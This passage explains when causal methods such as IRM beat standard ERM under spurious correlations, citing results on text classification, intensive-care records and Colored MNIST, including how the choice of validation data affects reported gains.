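Causal methods do better in tests where a spurious correlation reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares IRM with ERM on text classification. It combines three datasets with three ways of creating a misleading cue: the label produces the cue, the label and cue share a common cause, or the selection of examples links them. When the cue was reversed in the target domain, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. In the source domains, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM because it ignores a cue that works there.

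The gains are smaller in other settings. In the study of intensive care records described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found significant improvements over ERM only when the misleading cue was extremely strong and reversed in the target domain. Even then, the methods did much worse than ERM did without the cue.

A source domain with the reversed correlation can make special methods less necessary. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a third source domain to Colored MNIST. When colour had its usual link with the label in that domain, the standard methods still failed in the target. When the link was reversed, their accuracy in the target came much closer to their accuracy in the other domains. The reversed domain weakens the link between colour and label in the pooled data. In the worked example, if colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 20% of the time in the three source domains, it matches in only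 63% of the pooled data. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so even ERM should prefer it.

Without such a domain, a developer also has to choose how strongly to enforce invariance. The table shows the average accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained on Colored MNIST when they held out each of its three domains in turn.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
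| Spare images from the source domains | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| One source domain left out at a time | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Images from the target domain | 57.8% | 67.7% |

IRM is ten points ahead when settings are chosen using target data, but only half a point ahead when they are chosen using held-out source images. Colour is the better cue in the source domains, so validation there favours settings that let the network use it.
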